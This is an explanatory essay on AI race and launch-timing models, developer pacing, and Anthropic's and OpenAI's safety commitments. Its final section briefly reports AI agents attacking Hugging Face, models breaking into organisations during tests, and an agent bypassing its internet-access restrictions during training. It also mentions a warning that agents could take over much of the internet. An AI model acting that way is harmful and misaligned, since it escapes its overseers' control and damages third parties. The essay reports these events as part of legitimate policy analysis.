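Some of these results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. When the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of it each year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

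The assumed death rate also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. A constant rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year. The actual share is about 0.8% of the world's population, or 62 million people a year (170,000 a day), because most people now alive will die decades from now. With that lower rate and 10% safety progress, the acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 6%. Starting from a 20% risk, people would then wait several years instead of eight months.

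Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before general AI is possible from a later pause before full deployment. He expects a burst of safety progress at the start of the pause, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. He suggests that progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, then still fast for perhaps a year, before the easy problems run out. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many versions of the model, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years. It can even be worth reaching general AI sooner to start this productive period earlier.

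### Does this contradict differential technological development?

The 2026 advice resembles Bostrom's 2002 view, which also favored developing superintelligence early. It also keeps the principle's concern with order, since the most important safety work comes before full deployment. But the rule for ML safety researchers assumes that bringing general capabilities forward is harmful, while in many of Bostrom's scenarios doing so would be beneficial.

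However, the 2026 paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom's 2014 wording of the principle focused on technologies that raise existential risk, which matters more if future generations count. If civilisation could last ten million years, delaying superintelligence by a year would lose about a ten-millionth of that future, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify the delay. Bostrom planned to analyse timing from this perspective too, but left it for future work that he says "might never get done".

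A few readers thought that the paper relied too heavily on a narrow moral assumption that shouldn't guide society's decisions. One reply was that governments make decisions on an even narrower basis, since they care little about people in other countries, let alone people in future millennia. This may be true, but it doesn't show that anyone should ignore future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, classes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

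Counting future people doesn't always favour waiting, because other dangers could also destroy civilisation. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, people should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing proportionally faster than background risk is accumulating. For example, suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and the chance of a safe launch is 90%. Another year is worthwhile if it raises that chance to 90.2%, but not if it raises it only to 90.05%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent. He also warns that selfish people who want to survive should accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques could sometimes lead them to launch too early.

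### Can slowing AI down make matters worse?

Some people in the 2023 discussion gave worsening international politics as a reason to want general AI sooner. A slowdown could contribute to that decline. Bostrom worries that an AI pause would shift work to less careful developers or from civilian companies to the military, and that enforcing it could require a dangerous amount of state power. A pause that comes too early may also seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help.

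He also worries that a pause could build up an overhang, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends, before society has had a chance to adapt to weaker systems. In the worst case, the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, which nobody could control.

These drawbacks come mostly from government action or public campaigns. A safety researcher who leaves a training method unpublished doesn't create a police state or start an arms race. The researcher's restraint does postpone AI's benefits and prolong exposure to other risks, but only in proportion to the tiny delay it causes. An average researcher who holds back 2.6 minutes of capabilities progress a year has no practical reason to worry about causing a permanent ban.

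### How much do timelines matter?

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by decades. In January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years (Fortune, 2026). The AI Futures Project forecast in 2026 that coding would be automated in the late 2020s. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for general AI, assuming that it arrives before 2100 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

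If Amodei's prediction is right, about one year remained at the end of 2026, so an extra year would double the time available. If general AI arrives in 2050, an extra year would add only about 4%.

Timelines also affect f and v. If powerful AI is close, the field has little time to catch up on held-back progress, and safety research done now is already late-stage work. If f is 0.1 and v is 1.2, losing a year now is a net loss of 0.88 years of preparation. If powerful AI is decades away, f might be 0.5 and v 4, and losing a year now would be a net gain of one year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why short timelines usually strengthen the case for holding back. Christiano reached the same conclusion in 2023 for the case where catastrophically risky AI was very close.

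The relevant date is when AI becomes dangerous, which could be well before 2050 even if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but Amodei worries about something much narrower. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, he warned that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

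### Would an extra year or two be enough?

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. Whether he is right depends on how fast safety work progresses. Suppose the risk is 20%. If safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, the risk falls to 5% after two years. If it removes only a tenth of it each year, the risk falls to 16%. Reaching 1% would take about four years at the faster pace and 28 at the slower one.

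Lifland expects something closer to the slower pace. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research, and he wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Their disagreement over two years or many years of slowdown depends mainly on how fast safety work reduces the risk, and neither of them has a reliable measure of that.

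The measures Amodei has proposed since September would delay powerful AI by much less than a year. By Lifland's estimate, even the 60–90 day waiting period delays the automation of nearly all white-collar work by at most about five months. Anthropic's first step is an experiment with a 14-day wait, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

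## What do models of an AI race imply about holding back?

In the best-known model of an AI race, a capability gain makes disaster more likely if it goes to a developer who is behind, and less likely if it goes to the leader. If every developer gets the same gain, the risk doesn't change. In this model, publishing a safety method with a capability externality doesn't make the race itself more dangerous, so the reason to hold it back must be that everyone would have less time before powerful AI arrives. Later models complicate this result, and some raise a problem even for safety research with no capability externality.

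### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect this probability, because those teams never finish building their AI.

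A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams, and each knows both teams' capabilities. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and s the leader's safety level.

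1. To overtake, the follower has to set its own safety just below s − Δ.
2. It then wins, and its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s.
4. It therefore prefers to overtake when s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it sets its safety level s to Δ/e, capped at 1.

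With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but winning that way would be worth no more to it than the 0.2 it gets from letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4). The risk rises to 80% with a lead of 0.1 and falls to 40% with a lead of 0.3.

These figures are the best the two teams can hope for. If the follower drops all its precautions, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the risk rises from 60% to 80%. This is also an equilibrium, because neither team could do better by changing only its own choice, although the follower would rather lose than win. Armstrong and colleagues report only the safer equilibrium.

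### Who gains from a capability externality?

The risk in this model depends on the size of the lead, not on how capable the teams are. Suppose the lead is initially 0.2, and a safety project adds 0.1 units of capability as a side effect.

| Who gets the gain | New lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 60% |
| Only the leader | 0.3 | 40% |
| Only the follower | 0.1 | 80% |
| Both | 0.2 | 60% |

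A gain to the follower raises the risk unless the gain is more than twice the lead, in which case the follower moves ahead by a wider margin than the old leader had. With three or more teams, a gain to the team in third place doesn't change the risk unless that team overtakes the one in second.

In this model, keeping an efficient new training method in-house is the most dangerous option for a researcher at the trailing company, and publishing it is no worse than abandoning it. This is nearly the opposite of the usual intuition that secrecy is the cautious choice. But the model doesn't account for lost time, so a disaster in five years counts the same as one in fifty.

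In practice, a publication rarely helps all competitors equally. If the leader has already discovered the method privately, only the follower gains from the paper. If the method works best with a huge supply of chips, the leader may gain more. A published method can also let new competitors enter the race.

Ordinary research has a tiny effect on the lead. Suppose a lead of 0.2 represents three months. If the 2.6 minutes of capabilities progress that an average safety researcher produces in a year all went to the follower, the risk would rise by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A rare idea that gave the follower a month of progress would raise the risk from 60% to 73%.

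Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* supports the point about leaders with a different argument. It claims that capability research can make a rushed but reasonable developer willing to spend more on safety.

The result for followers is less certain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can deploy the technology or wait to understand it better. More powerful versions improve a state's chances of winning but raise the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides.

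A laggard with little chance of winning waits, and helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous. But a hostile laggard with a fair chance may gamble on a technology it barely understands. Catching up lets that laggard get the same performance more safely, so the risk can fall. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race, where those far behind give up and those slightly less far behind have the most reason to cheat.

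A leader in an AI race can also use its discoveries to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that a leader can sometimes reduce risk by sharing discoveries with a laggard who agrees not to pursue a different kind of technology. If the leader published those discoveries, the laggard could benefit from them without agreeing to anything.

### Number of teams and what they know

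Armstrong and colleagues also model races with more teams and less information. They assume each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A larger µ means capability matters more relative to precautions, so teams have less to gain by taking fewer precautions.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s. A small cut of size x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's. But the cut also makes its AI less safe in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs x/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

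s = µ / (e × n)

If each team knows only its own capability c, the result is

s = c / (e × n − e + 1)

In both cases s can't exceed 1. The table gives some overall risks calculated from the paper's formulas, averaged over the possible capabilities.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
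| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capabilities, including their own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on enmity and µ.

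More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) changes the earlier finding about information. It finds that states are usually safer when they know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own. States that discover their capabilities are far apart compete less. The exception is a race in which even a small lead in performance is enough to win. In that case, states that discover they are close cut safety drastically.

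Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, support the concern that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, and disaster becomes more likely if one of them builds general AI. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects success to leave it worse off on average. So a published method that lets more firms compete could be harmful even if it doesn't change the gap between the top two.

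### Can better safety methods make developers bolder?

Adding a detector to a fixed model does not advance capabilities, so it satisfies even the strict form of the rule. But a developer with a better detector may release a model it would otherwise have held back. This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer.

Whether risk compensation cancels the benefit of a safety improvement depends on the kind of improvement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets µ as how hard it is to build powerful AI relative to how hard it is to make that AI fully safe. Research that makes full safety easier therefore raises µ, which lowers the risk.

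In the two-team example, suppose a new method halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety. The follower now has to cut its safety level by 0.4 instead of 0.2 to make up a lead of 0.2. The leader can raise its safety level to 0.8 without tempting the follower to overtake, and the risk falls from 60% to 20%.

Now suppose a different method adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whatever other precautions a team takes. If the leader keeps its precautions at 0.4, its total chance of success is 50%. The follower could overtake with precautions just under 0.2 and succeed 30% of the time, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it gets from the leader's win. To stop this, the leader cuts its precautions to 0.3, which brings its total chance of success back to 40% and cancels the entire safety gain.

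The bonus starts to reduce the risk once the follower has no precautions left to cut. For example, a bonus of 30 percentage points reduces the risk from 60% to 50%.

*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by the group Modeling Cooperation, describes a similar pattern and introduces an interactive model of the tradeoff between safety and performance. Seat belts may encourage some careless driving, but this usually cancels only part of their benefit. Companies competing over AI can cancel the entire benefit of a safety improvement by choosing more powerful and riskier systems. But safety improvements always reduce risk for a company already at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance is too expensive to be practical. They can therefore be most useful to the companies that care least about safety.

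Stafford and colleagues find that a safety improvement can raise the total risk. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version available carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster per attempt, neither state deploys it. Between about 17% and 20%, in one equilibrium, they deploy it only if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both always deploy it. A safety method that lowers the risk per attempt from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore makes disaster more likely overall.

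That result applies only to a particular range of enmity. At higher enmity, states are willing to deploy riskier versions anyway, so making those versions safer is more likely to help. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because its model produces one only under restrictive assumptions. Losing some or all of the benefit of safety research seems a more realistic worry.

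Woodside and Hendrycks acknowledged part of this problem in *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They wrote that safety sells, so safety research could bring dangers closer by encouraging deployment. They considered this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They also argued that worrying about every such effect would count against even talking about existential risk, since that draws attention to AI and might attract investment.

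They are probably right about most individual methods. One better anomaly detector is unlikely to decide whether a company releases its next model. But the comparison with direct capabilities work is too favorable to safety methods, because safety researchers aren't choosing between a detector and a new training method. The argument is also about how soon danger arrives, and developers in a race can use up a safety gain even if that date doesn't change.

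RLHF is a more plausible case of a large effect. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF, by making models more reliable, may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. This mechanism is separate from the investment that followed ChatGPT.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share partial safety results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead. They were writing about weapons, and they warn against concluding that sharing safety research is always harmful. In the 2013 model, the best response for a safety researcher is to reduce how much speed developers lose by keeping precautions.

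### What if developers can slow down together?

Teams in the 2013 model make their choice once and can't respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research raises a capability threshold at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. If either firm exceeds the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or advance together along the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

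Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls as its rival advances. In the simplest case, the danger has the same intensity λ anywhere above the threshold. Starting level at the threshold, the firms face three possibilities:

- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), they can't sustain pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
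- If λ > (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

As in the two-team example, the kind of safety progress matters as well as the amount. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms can sustain pacing at a danger level of 0.6. If safety researchers reduce the danger to 0.4 without moving the threshold, the firms can no longer sustain pacing, because a disaster is too unlikely to deter them from racing. But if researchers leave the danger at 0.6 and make the threshold arrive sooner, raising g to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

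A published capability gain is also no longer neutral. It leaves the lead unchanged but uses up safety research's head start. Suppose both firms are at the threshold when a new method lifts both above it by 0.1. Even if they stop at once, safety research advancing at 0.5 needs 0.2 units of time to catch up, and both firms are in danger until it does. If the gain is too large, waiting is no longer worthwhile for them, and they keep racing. This is the strongest reason in any of these models for a researcher to hold back a method that would otherwise reach everyone.

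Secrecy between firms does harm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas ignorance was safest in the 2013 model. Firms see a rival's new capabilities only after a delay, when the rival deploys them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, so in part of the middle range pacing works only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is very high, pacing can work with any delay. A firm can therefore help by publishing information about its capabilities, even where publishing the methods behind them would do harm.

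*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: how heavily a developer discounts the future, how much of the danger falls on others, and the contest with rivals. A researcher whose work changes which developer is ahead mainly affects the contest. Even without rivals, an impatient developer that ignores harm to others could go too fast.

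### Do people behave like this?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

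The researchers had planned to test whether people played more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and found no significant difference. This is mild evidence against strong risk compensation, since players weren't noticeably bolder at the lower risk. Their general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

Later, unplanned analyses suggested that players respond to their opponents. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would play unsafe in the next round. Players who were behind also took more risks, as the follower does in the 2013 model, but the statistical evidence for this was borderline.

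The game differs importantly from an AI race because the setback affected only the player who took the risk, as in an earlier model in *To regulate or not* (2019). A developer who might also destroy its rivals could be more cautious because the stakes are higher, or less cautious because others would suffer much of the harm.

### What the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes several simplifying assumptions, including that all teams have the same enmity towards one another, that nobody is uncertain about how safe a project is, and that teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of adjusting over time. The assumption of certainty about safety may be the most misleading. In the model, a leader with a safety level of 0.4 knowingly accepts a 60% risk, whereas real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. The developer that most underestimates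 the danger may then set the pace, even if all of them would be cautious if they knew the true risk.

Racing may also reduce the amount of safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race leaves less time to work on alignment, diverts resources from safety and makes it harder for rivals such as the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. In the 2013 model, precautions depend only on what each team chooses, but the same precautions provide less safety if everyone has less safety knowledge to draw on.

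The models also assume that developers want to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that people may overestimate the rewards of winning. If so, some of the enmity in these models reflects a mistake that developers could correct. In the two-team example, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the risk from 60% to 20% without changing either team's capability.

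## Should safety-minded developers stay at the frontier?

Safety is a good reason for a developer to stay at the frontier, among those with the most capable models, only if that developer is likely to be ahead when it matters and would be much safer than whoever would otherwise lead. Companies have copied some of one another's less burdensome precautions, but when restraint requires a large sacrifice, there is little sign so far that one company's example leads others to hold back.

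### The case for building frontier models

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they build powerful AI partly to make it safer. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) names access to frontier models as a major reason the company exists. Many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level, so Anthropic doubts that researchers can make much progress on them with weaker ones. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to a written list of principles. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only work on them will produce convincing evidence of it.

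Anthropic argues that research on a model's inner workings or its training requires a developer's full access, which paying to use another company's model doesn't provide. Similarly, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models, though it adds that safety should progress faster relative to capability.

Developers also hope that staying at the frontier will give them influence. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect how AI changes society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic argues that if alignment methods make models more valuable to customers, other developers have a reason to invest in them. RLHF is its main example of useful alignment research, but critics see the commercial value of RLHF as a drawback.

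The remaining argument for staying at the frontier is that a less careful developer would otherwise lead. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Anthropic admits that this strategy could backfire. It wrote in 2023 that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It called the choice a balancing act but gave no way to measure the right balance.

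### How much safer would the leader have to be?

Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose powerful AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if an ordinary developer builds it first, and a 20% risk if a careful one does. By competing, the careful developer gets a 25% chance of being first. The overall risk falls to

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 30% = 27.5%

But competing also makes powerful AI arrive sooner. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then losing t years of that work multiplies the risk by 1/0.9ᵗ. Losing about ten months cancels out the careful developer's contribution, or two months if that developer has only a 5% chance of being first.

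For comparison, Christiano and his critic Oliver estimated that the whole ChatGPT release brought powerful AI forward by between one and 16 weeks. By these estimates, a developer with a good chance of leading could justify a few such releases, while one with a small chance might not be able to justify any.

The calculation also assumes that the other developers don't react. If the extra competition makes them cut precautions, raising their risk from 30% to just over 33%, the gain disappears even if powerful AI arrives no sooner.

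### Why critics doubt it

Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the argument that a team with "the purest motivations" has to race ahead of everyone else. They find it "highly dubious" that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they think putting the same resources into safety research might reduce the risk more.

The doubt about the lead is a more serious problem for a company than the point about resources. Whether a company diverts resources from safety research depends on where they come from. Investors who buy shares in a chatbot company would mostly not have funded safety research instead, but a philanthropist might have, and a talented researcher who joins the company could have worked on safety somewhere else.

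The argument from access is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who needs a stronger model can often wait until another company builds it. Most of the easy results that people find with early access to a new model would still be there a year later, so finding them first makes early access seem more valuable than it is. Very little of the work in the 2026 analysis of safety papers needed the most advanced models, though Anthropic could reply that its argument is about problems in future models.

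According to Soares, many capabilities researchers at leading companies justify their work by saying that they also help with alignment, or that alignment will get easier when powerful AI is near. He was fairly confident that a large share of them do more harm than good.

Anthropic's history includes a clear case of safety-minded people deliberately advancing capabilities. According to *Core views*, several of its future founders worked out in 2019 how predictably models improve as they get larger, and the team then led the effort to train GPT-3. They did this partly to get AI that could read and write, because such systems would be easier to train to engage with human values. Estimates of how little safety researchers accidentally speed up AI don't apply to a deliberate project like this.

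In his notes, *Anthropic*, Matuschak finds *Core views* unpersuasive because it doesn't address incentives. He thinks Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, and he wants an explanation of why they wouldn't. He also says the document doesn't discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories.

The company held back at first. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only when publicly available models had nearly caught up. It also generally did not publish its capabilities research. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models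 that it described as advancing the frontier, and the post says it did not clearly acknowledge a change of policy. It is hard to verify what people understood in private conversations, but the pressure Matuschak described would produce this kind of drift even if everyone involved had been sincere.

### The unilateralist's curse

A company that advances capabilities for the sake of safety also makes that decision for everyone who would have preferred it not to. Conjecture stressed in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that one group can push capabilities forward without input from any other alignment group, so more groups will do it than is ideal.

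This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, explain with a simple model. Suppose N developers are each considering the same step, and any of them can take it alone. The step's true value to the world is V, which is negative if the step does harm. Nobody knows V. Each developer makes an independent estimate, equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. Then the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is

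P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer takes the harmful step 16% of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one takes it is 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

In the model, the harm comes from letting the most optimistic developer decide for everyone, even though no developer is selfish or makes biased estimates. A real case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have released them, and the landowner who did, Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm. The rabbits became one of the country's worst pests.

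Bostrom and his coauthors suggest several remedies. Developers can pool their evidence, or they can leave the decision to a law or an institution even when they privately disagree with it. If they can't communicate, each can estimate the step's value assuming that everybody else who considered it decided against it. In one version of the model, in which good and bad steps are equally common, four developers do best if each acts only when it estimates the step's value at above 1. This lowers the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 from 50% to about 9%, while the chance that somebody takes a step worth +1 falls only from nearly 100% to 94%.

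This caution can go too far. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his coauthors concede in a later version of their paper that the historical record doesn't support their advice to conform. If most steps people take without permission turn out well, a rule against them does more harm than good. The advice makes more sense when a mistake would be irreversible, since there may be no chance to learn from it.

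The unilateralist's curse is more useful for explaining how a race can start than for deciding whether a careful company should join one. Once a race has started, the company can't prevent it by staying out. But the curse applies again to each larger training run, because the most optimistic of the leading developers decides whether to take that step. A safety-minded company that joins the frontier adds one more developer that could be wrong about that decision.

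An agreement to slow down poses the same problem in reverse. It works only if every developer takes part, so the developer who sees the least value in slowing down decides whether it holds.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to restrain itself even if that put it at a disadvantage to competitors who didn't. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

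The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped this promise. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer, and that if a careful one stops while others continue, it could lose the ability to do safety research and the world could become less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

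An appendix to the policy says what Anthropic will still do, depending on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
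| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither commitment to delay covers a close race against a careless competitor. In the 2013 race model, a race is dangerous when the lead is small. Anthropic therefore still promises to wait in the cases where waiting is least likely to let a less careful developer overtake it. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, and the policy still included an appendix on competitors.

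The reasoning describes the incentives well, but it weakens the case for being at the frontier. A careful leader reduces risk only by acting differently from the developer who would have led instead. Suppose that in a close race the careful developer ends up with a 28% risk, compared with 30% for its rivals. Its 25% chance of being first is then worth only about two months of lost time, down from ten.

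Some differences would remain. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The company also sets public safety goals and promises to grade its progress towards them. These measures may help outsiders notice a danger, but none requires the company to stop.

### Would OpenAI step aside?

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building general AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise implies that a careful developer might do the most for safety by letting another project finish first.

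It also left a lot to OpenAI's judgement. The company would work out the details case by case, and a developer in a close race has strong reason to doubt that its rival is safe enough to deserve help.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out the principles that guide OpenAI's work and doesn't include the promise. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise. But Altman didn't say that the principles replaced the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June. He also wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

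Altman also gave a different reason to compete. According to Euronews, he compared general AI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this has little reason to help a single careful project win, but wide sharing also gives more people the chance to act on an overly optimistic judgment.

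### Did competitors copy the restraint?

Other developers copied some of the less demanding parts of Anthropic's old policy. In a review of that policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also built filters, much like Anthropic's, to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, and some of these changes might have happened anyway. Still, it is the best evidence that a developer at the frontier can change what other developers do.

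Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. That part of the plan didn't work. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish.

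Anthropic also says that the US government prioritised competitiveness and growth, and that safety won little support at the federal level. A single company may be unable to provide some of the strictest protections. The research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

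The precautions that spread were public, specific and practical. Anthropic says that the protections placed a reasonable burden on its operations, and a competitor could adopt them without falling behind. A developer that pauses for a long time risks falling behind, but this evidence doesn't show that competitors would exploit a pause, because Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation of a problem that it said hadn't yet occurred.

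### The summer of 2026

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. If such tools let developers slow down together and check that the others had done so, they would remove Anthropic's main reason for refusing to commit to a pause alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic did interrupt some of their training that summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic had found that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, and it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that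 OpenAI was pausing again because an agent had bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training.

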